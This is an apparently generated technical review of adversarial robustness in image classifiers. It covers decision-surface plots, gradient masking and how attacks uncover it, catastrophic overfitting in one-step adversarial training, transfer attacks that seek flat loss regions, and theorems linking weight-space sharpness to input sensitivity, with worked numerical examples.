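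Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy copies, not from the clean image, but the theorem means that a network can be robust around noisy images only if its error rate in noise is extremely low.

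The linear explanation fails if taken literally. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one, so an image and its FGSM example would have to share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along the line between the two and found that they usually lie in different regions. The line crosses more boundaries in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. This does not conflict with the distances that Ford and colleagues measured, because a path can cross many linear pieces and still climb at a roughly steady rate, which is all the cancellation argument needs. But PGD, unlike FGSM, can exploit the changes of slope along the way, and Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed slightly against the initial gradient.

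### From the loss to the decision

Plotting the loss is a poor way to see where the prediction changes, because the loss has no fixed value at which a correct answer becomes wrong and is nearly constant wherever the network is confident. Suppose a ten-class network gives the same raw score, or logit, to all nine wrong classes. The loss is 2.30 when the correct logit equals the others, 0.06 when it leads by 5 and 0.003 when it leads by 8. The last two values look the same on a plot.

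Yu and colleagues therefore plotted the lead itself in their 2018 study,

M(x) = Z_y(x) − the largest Z_i(x) among the wrong classes,

where Z_i is the logit of class i. They called this the decision surface. It is positive where the network is right and negative where it is wrong, and the contour M = 0 is the decision boundary.

Yu and colleagues plotted the surface along the directions of three attacks. One raises the loss on the correct class, another lowers the loss on the class the network rates least likely, and the third, due to Carlini and Wagner, directly reduces the correct class's lead. In all three plots, the contour lines were close together along the attack direction, and the boundary was sometimes less than one pixel step (1/255) from the image, whereas it was far away along a random direction. Yu and colleagues concluded that the attacks all work by crossing the boundary along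 the shortest path. The plots do show that each attack finds a steep way down, but they can't show whether the three paths run close together, because each plot has its own attack as an axis.

The same kind of plot revealed a difference between the two CIFAR-10 ResNets whose weight-loss surfaces had looked alike. The input image sat on a sharp peak of the decision surface for the ordinary network and on a plateau for the adversarially trained one. A pair of MNIST networks showed the same contrast. The robust one kept about 88% accuracy for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its plateau extended to about that distance even in the adversarial direction.

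The input plots agree with the results of the attacks on these networks, but there is no similar check on the weight plots. Yu and colleagues drew the weight plots with settings similar to those of Li and colleagues, and random slices can miss the steepest directions. The two networks may therefore have differed in worst-case sharpness even though their weight plots matched.

### Can slope and curvature predict robustness?

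Yu and colleagues also proposed to estimate robustness without running any attack. Let J be the gradient of the lead with respect to the image, and λᵢ the eigenvalues of its Hessian. To second order, a change δ alters the lead by at most

Σ|Jᵢ||δᵢ| + ½ Σ|λᵢ|yᵢ²,

where yᵢ is the component of δ along the i-th eigenvector. If this total is smaller than the lead, the prediction cannot change, as long as the second-order approximation holds. They took the average sizes of the Jᵢ and λᵢ as their robustness indicator.

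On 100 MNIST test images, the |Jᵢ| summed to about 500 for the ordinary network and about 50 for the robust one. The corresponding figures for the Hessian were 1.26 and 0.53. If both networks had a lead of 10 and no curvature, the ordinary one would be safe up to 10/500 = 0.02 per pixel and the robust one up to 10/50 = 0.2.

That calculation requires the lead, but the indicator omits it. Rescaling the logits therefore changes the indicator, as it does adaptive sharpness, without changing the predictions. The curvature term also misses the bends in a ReLU network's lead. The lead is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and a Hessian computed at the image doesn't capture the bends where the pieces meet.

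Training a network to have a smaller J tests this more directly. Yu and colleagues added a penalty on J to the training loss of a CIFAR-10 network, then attacked the network with ten steps of iterated FGSM. At a budget of 3/255, its accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network and 64.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 9/255, the figures were 20.3%, 0.0% and 41.1%. Reducing the slope at the image therefore helped a good deal against small perturbations and less against larger ones, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited range of the Taylor approximation. Penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy instead gave an accuracy of only 2.6% at 3/255. They think this is because the softmax and the cross-entropy already make that gradient very small.

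The MNIST results are evidence against the indicator at larger budgets. The penalty reduced J to about a tenth of its ordinary value and the Hessian to about a third, while adversarial training reduced them to about a tenth and two fifths. The two comparisons used separately trained baselines, so they are not perfectly matched, but by the indicator, the two networks should have been about equally robust. At a budget of 0.3, however, the penalised network kept 26.7% accuracy under the iterated attack, compared with roughly 88% for the adversarially trained one.

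### How many directions lead to an error?

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, group the plots of Yu and colleagues with projections that distort distances and can place different inputs at the same spot. That criticism does not quite fit the formula for V(i, j), which assigns a single input to each point of the plot. A slice also covers only two directions out of 3,072, which is a more serious limit.

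For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the smallest change that crossed the decision boundary, then for the smallest one perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions found so far. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, and it was usually not much greater between the directions than along them. The changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction for an ordinary network, but became noticeable at about the twentieth for an adversarially trained one, whose boundary was further away and less curved.

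An image is therefore close to errors throughout a sizeable subspace, which fits the many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found. Random noise still falls mostly outside this subspace, because a random direction has on average only 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional subspace. The measured distances may make the boundary look somewhat smoother than it is, since Paiton and colleagues left out crossings that would have needed illegal pixel values. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions remained.

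### Why flat regions of high loss transfer

An attacker often cannot compute gradients for the network under attack, the victim, and instead attacks a surrogate network, hoping that the result also fools the victim. A stronger attack on the surrogate can be less likely to fool the victim. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that FGSM transferred better than PGD from a neural network for malware detection to a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees. The paper attributes this to PGD fitting the example too closely to the local curvature of the surrogate.

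For example, suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak, 5 − 50u², and a broad one, 4 − 2u², where u is the distance from the top. An attack that maximises the loss ends at the narrow peak, which is higher. Now suppose the victim has the same loss surface shifted by 0.3. At the top of the surrogate's narrow peak, the victim's loss is only 0.5, which is below log 2, so its answer must be right. At the top of the broad peak, the victim's loss is 3.82, which is high enough to guarantee a wrong answer when there are ten classes.

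Several attacks deliberately look for broad peaks, which are flat maxima of the loss over the input. This flatness is separate from whether the surrogate's weights lie at a flat minimum. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss within a small ball around the adversarial example. Penalising gradient norm (PGN) maximises the loss minus a multiple of the gradient's size at random nearby points. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) favours neighbourhoods where the loss has a high average and a low standard deviation, and samples the points where that combination is worst. Maximin expected flatness (MEF) uses the same sampling.

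Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared these methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column below averages each method's success rate over seven other networks, three convolutional and four based on transformers.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average success on seven others |
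|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| RAP | 99.9% | 58.4% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 75.7% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% |

Iterating FGSM doubled its success on the surrogate but reduced its success on other models. Part of that drop may come from smaller perturbations rather than overfitting to the surrogate. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget. The iterated version takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget, so it moves a pixel that far only if the gradient at that pixel keeps the same sign at every step.

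The flat-region attacks also use far more computation. Qiu and colleagues count 10 gradient computations per image for a basic iterated attack with momentum, 400 for PGN and 2,500 for RAP. But the extra computation doesn't fully explain their success. When both methods used 200 gradients, Qiu and colleagues' own method transferred from a ResNet-50 with 94.0% success, compared with 79.3% for an attack that averages nearby gradients without seeking flatness.

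Qiu and colleagues compared nine attacks and found that those whose adversarial examples lay in flatter regions tended to transfer better. The rank correlation between transfer and the average slope around the examples was −0.90 with the ResNet-50 as surrogate and −0.87 with another surrogate. There were clear exceptions. For example, RAP's examples lay in flatter regions than PGN's on both surrogates, but PGN's transferred better by about ten percentage points.

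Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, argue that flatness does not guarantee transfer. They derived an upper limit on how much an example's loss can change between surrogate and victim. The limit has terms for the difference between the two networks on the original images, the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example, and its second derivatives there. They define flatness as a small gradient, which even the narrowest peak has at its top. For RAP, flatness means that the loss stays high throughout a neighbourhood. This definition already covers much of the second-derivative term, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

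Under either definition, the bound still includes a term for the difference between the networks. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) has a similar term in its bound, and predicts that flatness will help only if the attacker limits that difference. Wang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained victim misclassified 39.7% of the examples from iterated FGSM and 47.6% of those from MEF, so seeking flat regions gained only eight percentage points. The average gain against the seven ordinary networks was 67 points.

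## When does the loss around an input look falsely safe?

When PGD fails to raise the loss on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be one that the gradients don't lead to, which is called gradient masking. A masked network scores well against gradient attacks, and the loss around an input can look flat even though small changes to the image would still produce a wrong answer.

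### How gradients stop being useful

The simplest way to mask a network's gradients is to multiply its logits by a large number. Suppose the correct logit leads all the others by 10, and we multiply every logit by 20. This leaves the adversarial examples unchanged, but the lead is now 200, and each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a sum of terms, each multiplied by one of those probabilities. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it would still work with a tiny gradient, but the sign of zero is zero and the image never moves. On a plot, the loss is flat until it rises steeply near the decision boundary. If the plotted plane doesn't reach the boundary, the whole plot looks flat.

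A step that isn't differentiable has a similar effect. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does any other value between 0.6 and 0.7. The loss therefore stays constant until some pixel crosses a threshold, then jumps. A fine enough plot looks like a staircase. Between jumps the gradient is zero, which gives ordinary PGD no direction in which to change the input.

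Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round this by computing the output with the real encoding but the gradient with a smooth ramp in its place. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough for an attack to increase the loss. The defence, which combined the encoding with adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

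Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it. One resized each ImageNet photograph to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and then padded it at random to 331, so the loss surface changes slightly with each evaluation. A plot that uses a new random draw at every grid point looks jagged, while a plot that uses one fixed draw shows a surface that may never occur again. PGD stalls because a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next.

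The designers of the resizing defence attacked it with a small set of fixed resizing patterns, and it kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over randomly drawn patterns at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times.

These were two of nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference. All nine were presented, without proofs, as robust to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

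### A small bump that hides a steep rise

A network can also mask its gradients without any special component. Let t be the change to one pixel, in units of the budget, and suppose the loss follows straight lines between these points:

| t | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 3 |

At the image, the loss rises to the left, so FGSM jumps to t = −1, where the loss is lower than at the start. PGD with steps of 0.25 first moves to −0.25. The loss there rises to the right, so PGD steps back to 0 and keeps alternating between these two points. A close-up that stops at t = 0.1 shows only a bump to the left that peaks 0.05 above the loss at the image. Yet at t = 1 the loss is high enough that a ten-class classifier must give a wrong answer, and PGD would climb there from any starting point beyond t = 0.1.

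Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found bumps like this in Inception v3, an ImageNet network that earlier researchers had trained on one-step attacks. Such training minimises the loss at the point the attack reaches. That loss can be small because the network is robust, or because the surface bends near each image and leads the attack to a harmless point. They plotted the loss along the network's own signed gradient and along that of a different network. The close-up showed sharp curvature around the image, and the wider view showed a steeper rise in a direction that the network's own gradient did not point to.

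They then compared this network with an ordinary Inception v3. Both misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images. The table gives their error rates at a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

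The network was still vulnerable after training, although the one-step result alone suggests that training had nearly solved the problem. Examples made using another network did more damage than examples made using the network's own gradients, and a random first step did more damage than a first step along the gradient. The masked network's gradients were also larger on average than the ordinary network's, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so masking doesn't require a small slope at the image.

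Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on adversarial examples computed from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot distort. This reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but the trained networks remained vulnerable to attacks that took a random step and then used the trained network's own gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on one-step attacks abruptly loses its robustness to many-step attacks, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even rises. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, a one-step attack, and saw its accuracy under ten-step PGD drop from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. In a rerun with more frequent measurements, the collapse took about 75 weight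 updates. Accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse, so neither of the usual measurements revealed it.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) plots the input-loss surface for collapsed networks on CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images. In all three plots, the loss has a bump close to the image and then flattens farther out along the FGSM direction. Networks trained without attacks also have distorted surfaces, but with no common pattern.

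The bump makes FGSM accuracy rise and fall as the budget grows. A CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255 had an FGSM accuracy of 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Its accuracy under PGD was at most 0.2% at all three budgets. The 91.3% is higher than the accuracy of such networks on unaltered images, which is about 84%. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting". Training with a fixed step size lowers the loss at the end of the step but not between there and the original image.

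To detect the distortion, they compare two input gradients, one before the attack's step δ and one after it:

PertAlign = cos(∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ)),

where x′ is the image plus a little random noise. If the surface is nearly linear, the gradient keeps its direction and the value is close to 1. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is (1, −0.2) at the image and (0, 0.8) where FGSM lands, so PertAlign is about −0.2.

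The measure is second-order because a small step of size α in direction v changes the gradient g by about αHv, where H is the Hessian over the input. The part of Hv perpendicular to g turns the gradient through an angle of roughly α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. One minus the cosine of a small angle is half its square, so

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖².

For small steps, PertAlign misses curvature along the gradient itself, because such curvature changes the gradient's length but not its direction. It adds almost no computation, since one-step training already computes the first gradient to make the adversarial example and nearly all of the second to update the weights. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall about 50 updates before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. Pan found a similar warning in the angle between the FGSM and PGD directions, which widened over 200 to 300 updates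 before the collapse.

The SORA training method uses the same two gradients to choose its step size. If the slope along the FGSM direction halves over a step, a parabola with those slopes peaks at twice the length of that step, and going further would overshoot the peak. SORA estimates the distance to the peak with a simplified formula, caps it at twice the budget, and gives each pixel a random step between zero and the capped value. The next table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for one architecture at a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM is another one-step method that adds strong noise first, and PathMNIST is a set of tissue images.

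| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

The two CIFAR columns provide little evidence about the second-order measure, because SORA used the maximum step almost throughout training there. PathMNIST is a better test, and accuracy there under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% when Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step size. But their claim that SORA matches or beats every other fast method in all settings is too strong. With a wider network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SORA reached 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM.

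Catastrophic overfitting can also fail to show up when training loss is plotted against the weights. The training loss is measured under a one-step attack, so it stays low wherever that attack fails. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which still had 44–46% robust accuracy after the current weights had collapsed. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value.

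### Checking whether flatness is real

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with it.
- An unlimited budget does not give 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

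Each sign shows that a gradient attack is failing, but a network can show none of them and still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) describes recent cases of masking in adversarial training and in defences that clean images with diffusion models, and concludes that no single procedure covers every setting.

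**More steps and restarts** can reveal that an attack stopped too early. Pan's collapsed network appeared to have 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it. Three steps of that size can move a pixel by only 6/255 from its starting point. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) increased the number of steps from 10 to 500, and two of the defences it compared lost accuracy sharply. Restarts help when the loss is bumpy. In the one-pixel example, at least 45% of random starts reach the peak, so ten starts would all miss it less than 0.3% of the time. But more steps and restarts don't help if the gradient is zero wherever the attack lands.

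A loss that levels off during an attack doesn't prove that a network is robust either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar changes in gradient direction. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better.

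**Raising the budget** tests the attack itself. Every change allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 5/255, so accuracy under a perfect attack cannot rise as the budget grows. The jump in accuracy under FGSM from 38.2% to 91.3% therefore proves that FGSM was missing adversarial examples. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. Passing this check doesn't show that the attack works at the original budget, because a large step can get past a bump in the loss that traps a small step.

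Attacks that don't use a network's own gradients can find errors that masked gradients hide. Examples transferred from another adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67%, compared with the 80% its designers had reported against an attack with full access to the network. If these attacks fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because transferred examples and random changes can both miss errors within the allowed perturbation size.

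**Other loss functions** can keep the gradient from vanishing when outputs saturate. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the correct class's lead over the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 20 multiplies both the lead and the gap by 20, so the ratio and its gradient with respect to the input stay the same. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with an adaptive form of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 44.06% with cross-entropy, 39.59% with DLR and 38.81% when the attack aimed at specific wrong classes, which took about six times as long. Changing the loss does not restore a gradient lost at a non-differentiable step.

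AutoAttack combines several of these checks, including different losses and a search without gradients. On PathMNIST, the N-FGSM networks kept 18.84% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 1.90% under AutoAttack.

**Finer grids** show narrow bumps and steps that a coarse plot skips, but a fine grid over a small area can miss a rise outside it. In the one-pixel example, a grid with a spacing of 1 shows the rise to 3 but not the bump that traps PGD, while a close-up from −0.5 to 0.1 shows the bump but not the rise. The choice of axes matters as much as the spacing. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the cross-entropy along the gradient and a random direction, and treats a flatter surface as evidence of greater robustness. On a masked network, the loss could look flat in both directions, because the gradient is misleading and random changes are mostly harmless. The plot by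 Tramèr and colleagues showed the hidden rise because one of its axes came from a different network.

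## Why might a sharp minimum make a network sensitive to its inputs?

The first layer of a neural network multiplies its weights by the input, so a change to one can have the same effect as a change to the other. This suggests some link between how the loss varies with the weights and how it varies with the input. *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) used this fact to argue that a network whose output resists noise in the first-layer weights also resists noise in the input. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) used it to prove theorems connecting flat minima to adversarial robustness.

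### Moving the image or moving the weights

Let W be the weight matrix of a fully connected first layer. The later layers receive the image x only through the product Wx. Adding δ to the image turns this product into Wx + Wδ. We can get the same result with the original image by adding the matrix

V = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

to W, because xᵀx = ‖x‖² and therefore Vx = Wδ. Other weight changes would also work, but V is the smallest. Its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. This is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

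For example, suppose W doubles the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged. Let x = (3, 4) and δ = (0.1, 0). Then Wδ = (0.2, 0), and V adds 0.024 and 0.032 to the two weights in the first row. This changes the first entry of the product by 3 × 0.024 + 4 × 0.032 = 0.2, which matches Wδ, and V has a length of 0.04.

If the loss on x stays low under every change to W of length up to r, it therefore stays low under every change to x of length up to r‖x‖/‖W‖. The usual limit on perturbations to CIFAR-10 images is 8/255 per pixel value. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, changing every value by that much moves the image by 6.3% of its length, so r would have to be at least 6.3% of ‖W‖ to cover such changes. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) also treats changes to the input as changes to the weights, but notes that extra terms appear if the correct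 label also changes near the example.

The argument holds only if the loss on x itself stays low, but sharpness describes the average loss over a dataset. If V raises the loss on one image from 0 to 10 and leaves the loss on the other 49,999 unchanged, the average rises by only 0.0002. V also acts on any other image x′, with the same effect as adding δ(x·x′)/‖x‖² to it. An attacker can choose a different δ for each image, whereas a single weight change has the effect of adding nearly the same δ to all images that resemble x.

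### From a weight change back to an input change

The claim that sharp minima cause fragility needs the reverse argument, from a harmful weight change to a harmful input change. For a given change ΔW to the first layer, some δ must solve

Wδ = ΔW·x.

A solution exists for every ΔW only if the rows of W are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as first-layer units. With a 784-pixel image, a layer of 500 units can meet this condition, but a layer of 1,000 can't. The solution may also be very large. Suppose W multiplies the second input by 0.01, and x is again (3, 4). Adding 0.01 to that weight doubles it, and the only way to produce the same effect by changing the input is to double the second input from 4 to 8.

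Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, consider changes to all the weights and require only the network's final output to match. They show that every weight change of length up to γ has a matching input change of length at most

(σ_max / σ_min) · γ,

taking the largest such ratio over the dataset. Here σ_max is the largest singular value of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of its derivatives with respect to the input. They conclude that stability in either space induces stability in the other. But if some combination of outputs barely responds to the input, σ_min is close to zero and the matching input change can be far larger than any realistic budget. The proof also relies on a Taylor expansion, so it is most reliable for small changes.

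Sharpness can also increase σ_max. For the two-weight network from earlier, the radius is seven times as large at the sharp setting (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so the greater sharpness there does not imply that a smaller input change will do damage.

### How sharpness limits average sensitivity

The same product gives a relation between gradients. Let f be the network's output, taken as a single number for simplicity, and let q be its gradient with respect to Wx. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is qxᵀ, with length ‖q‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀq, with length at most ‖W‖‖q‖. Dividing one by the other gives

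‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

To bring in sharpness, Ma and Ying use the squared loss, ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² averaged over n training points. Each point contributes two terms to the Hessian over the weights. One is the weight gradient of f multiplied by its own transpose, and the other is the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ multiplied by the second derivatives of f. If the network fits every point exactly, the errors are zero and only the first term remains. The trace of the Hessian is then the mean squared length of the weight gradient. The first layer's share can't exceed the total, so

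mean of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) · trace.

The left-hand side is also a curvature. At an exact fit, the squared loss has no slope with respect to the input, and its only non-zero curvature is ‖∇ₓf‖². Low curvature with respect to the weights therefore limits the curvature with respect to the input, averaged over the training images, as long as ‖W‖ is not too large.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, extended the result to the slope of the loss near a minimum that fits the data only approximately. The mean squared slope over the training images is at most about 2 × the largest loss on any training point × the trace × the same factor, ‖W‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖².

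### Flat but sensitive, sharp but insensitive

The bound is only an upper limit, so a network at a sharp minimum need not be sensitive to its inputs. The trace includes gradients for every layer, and a later layer can have large gradients even if the output barely responds to the input.

A network at a flat minimum can also be very sensitive to its inputs if ‖W‖ is large. For example, the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits a single training point x = (1, 0) with target 1 whenever w₁ = 1, whatever the value of w₂. The trace is 1 for every w₂, because the weight gradient is x. But if w₂ = 100, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.01 changes the output from 1 to 2. The gradient bound holds with equality here, but the sensitivity varies only with ‖W‖, since the sharpness is constant. The example is more extreme than a typical trained network, because training on this point would never change w₂ from its starting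 value, which is usually small, and weight decay would shrink it.

In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) explain why this can happen in deeper networks too. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian usually come from a part of it that contains the input derivatives of every layer except the first, so making W more sensitive to the input doesn't necessarily make the minimum sharper.

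Adaptive sharpness doesn't solve this problem. In the linear example, multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight and adding the results gives 1² × 1 + 100² × 0 = 1. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown proved in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) that adaptive sharpness limits sensitivity to changes measured relative to each input's own value. A pixel with the value 0 therefore contributes nothing to the limit, although an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change it.

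The derivation also assumes that every entry of W can change independently. Ma and Ying include convolutional networks in their framework, but a convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position, so the bound can fail. Suppose two pixels both have the value 1, the first layer multiplies each by the same weight w = 1, and the next layer subtracts the second result from the first. The input gradient is (1, −1), which has length 1.41. The effects of w at the two pixels cancel, so the derivative with respect to w is zero, and the first-layer bound is zero too. Including the second layer's weights raises the bound only to 1, still less than 1.41.

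### Limiting the worst training point

Even where the bound holds, it limits only the average squared gradient over the training points. If there are 10,000 points and the gradient is zero at all but one, the squared gradient at that point is 10,000 times the mean, so its gradient is 100 times the root mean square. An attacker could exploit that point even though the trace is small.

Ma and Ying argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches, tends to avoid minima like this. In a network with one weight, near a minimum that fits the data, an update on one training point multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa², where η is the learning rate and a is the weight gradient at that point. Suppose the dataset has two points, with a² = 0 and a² = 30, and η = 0.1. Gradient descent on the whole dataset uses the average, 15, so each update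 multiplies the distance by −0.5 and the weight converges. SGD with one point per batch multiplies the distance by either 1 or −2, so the mean squared distance grows by a factor of 2.5 per update and SGD leaves the minimum. If both points had a² = 15, the trace would be the same, but SGD would converge.

In general, if the k-th moment of the distance stays bounded, the average of a²ᵏ over the training points is at most

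2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹ / ηᵏ

for each weight, where B is the batch size. Larger learning rates and smaller batches give a tighter limit. Higher powers also restrict outliers more strongly. In Ma and Ying's theorem for the most sensitive training point, the number of points n enters as n^(1/2k). For 10,000 points, this factor is 100 when k = 1 but only 2.5 when k = 5.

They then use the equivalence between V and δ to extend the limit from the training points to small regions around them. If the weight gradient at a training point grows by no more than about a factor of C while the weights move a short distance, the input gradient stays limited while the image moves a corresponding distance. This smoothness is an assumption about the network, and the theorem does not cover images far from the training data.

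The resulting limits are too loose to guarantee robustness in practice. In one experiment, Ma and Ying trained a network with about 900,000 weights on 5,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 20, k = 5, and both C and the ratio between the weight and image norms set to 1, their theorem would allow the output to change by about 4 when the image moves by only 0.001.

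### Do sharpness and sensitivity rise together?

Because the bounds are loose and hold in only one direction, they don't imply that sharper networks will usually be more sensitive, and experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

Ma and Ying trained fully connected networks on FashionMNIST and small convolutional networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size and repeating each setting five times. They computed the root mean square of the weight gradients and of the input gradients over the training images. The two were strongly correlated, and both tended to be small when the learning rate was large and the batches were small. They found a similar pattern for a 14-layer residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100. They did not test the networks under attack.

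Ma and Ying also checked whether ‖W‖ made the bound much weaker during training. In the FashionMNIST network, the average norm of W rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.26 after 20,000 updates and 2.27 after 50,000, so the factor ‖W‖² in the bound grew almost fivefold before levelling off. They point out that SGD tends to keep the sizes of the weights in neighbouring layers balanced, so it doesn't normally find solutions with very large weights in the first layer and very small ones in the second.

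Chen and colleagues tested the connection on more networks, training 100 for each of three combinations of architecture and dataset. They used the squared loss and varied the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. Their main measure was maximum local sensitivity, the fastest rate at which a small input change can alter the output, averaged over the data. Sharpness correlated positively with this measure in all three combinations.

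The bound tracked sensitivity less well than the sharpness term alone. For the fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, the bound, which also includes ‖W‖, was negatively correlated with the sensitivity it limits. The bound was loose mainly because it replaces first-layer gradients with gradients for all the weights, and without that step the correlation was positive. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a sensitivity measure that adds up the effects of changes to every layer's input. The bound on this measure correlated positively with the measured values in all their experiments. But the measure includes changes to internal signals that an attacker may be unable to produce by changing the image.

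Among 181 pretrained vision transformers, models with lower adaptive sharpness generally had lower sensitivity multiplied by input size. There were clear exceptions, including a cluster of MobileViT models, and the correlation disappeared without the corrections for scale. These models differ in architecture and training as well as sharpness, so the trend can't show that one property causes the other.

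Chen and colleagues see their results as evidence that sharpness measures how strongly a network compresses nearby inputs into similar outputs, and only indirectly how well it generalises. Their interpretation applies most directly to the training data. When they recalculated sharpness on test images for a VGG-11 network, it rose during training instead of falling, and maximum local sensitivity also rose. Sharpness was higher still on the test images that the network misclassified.

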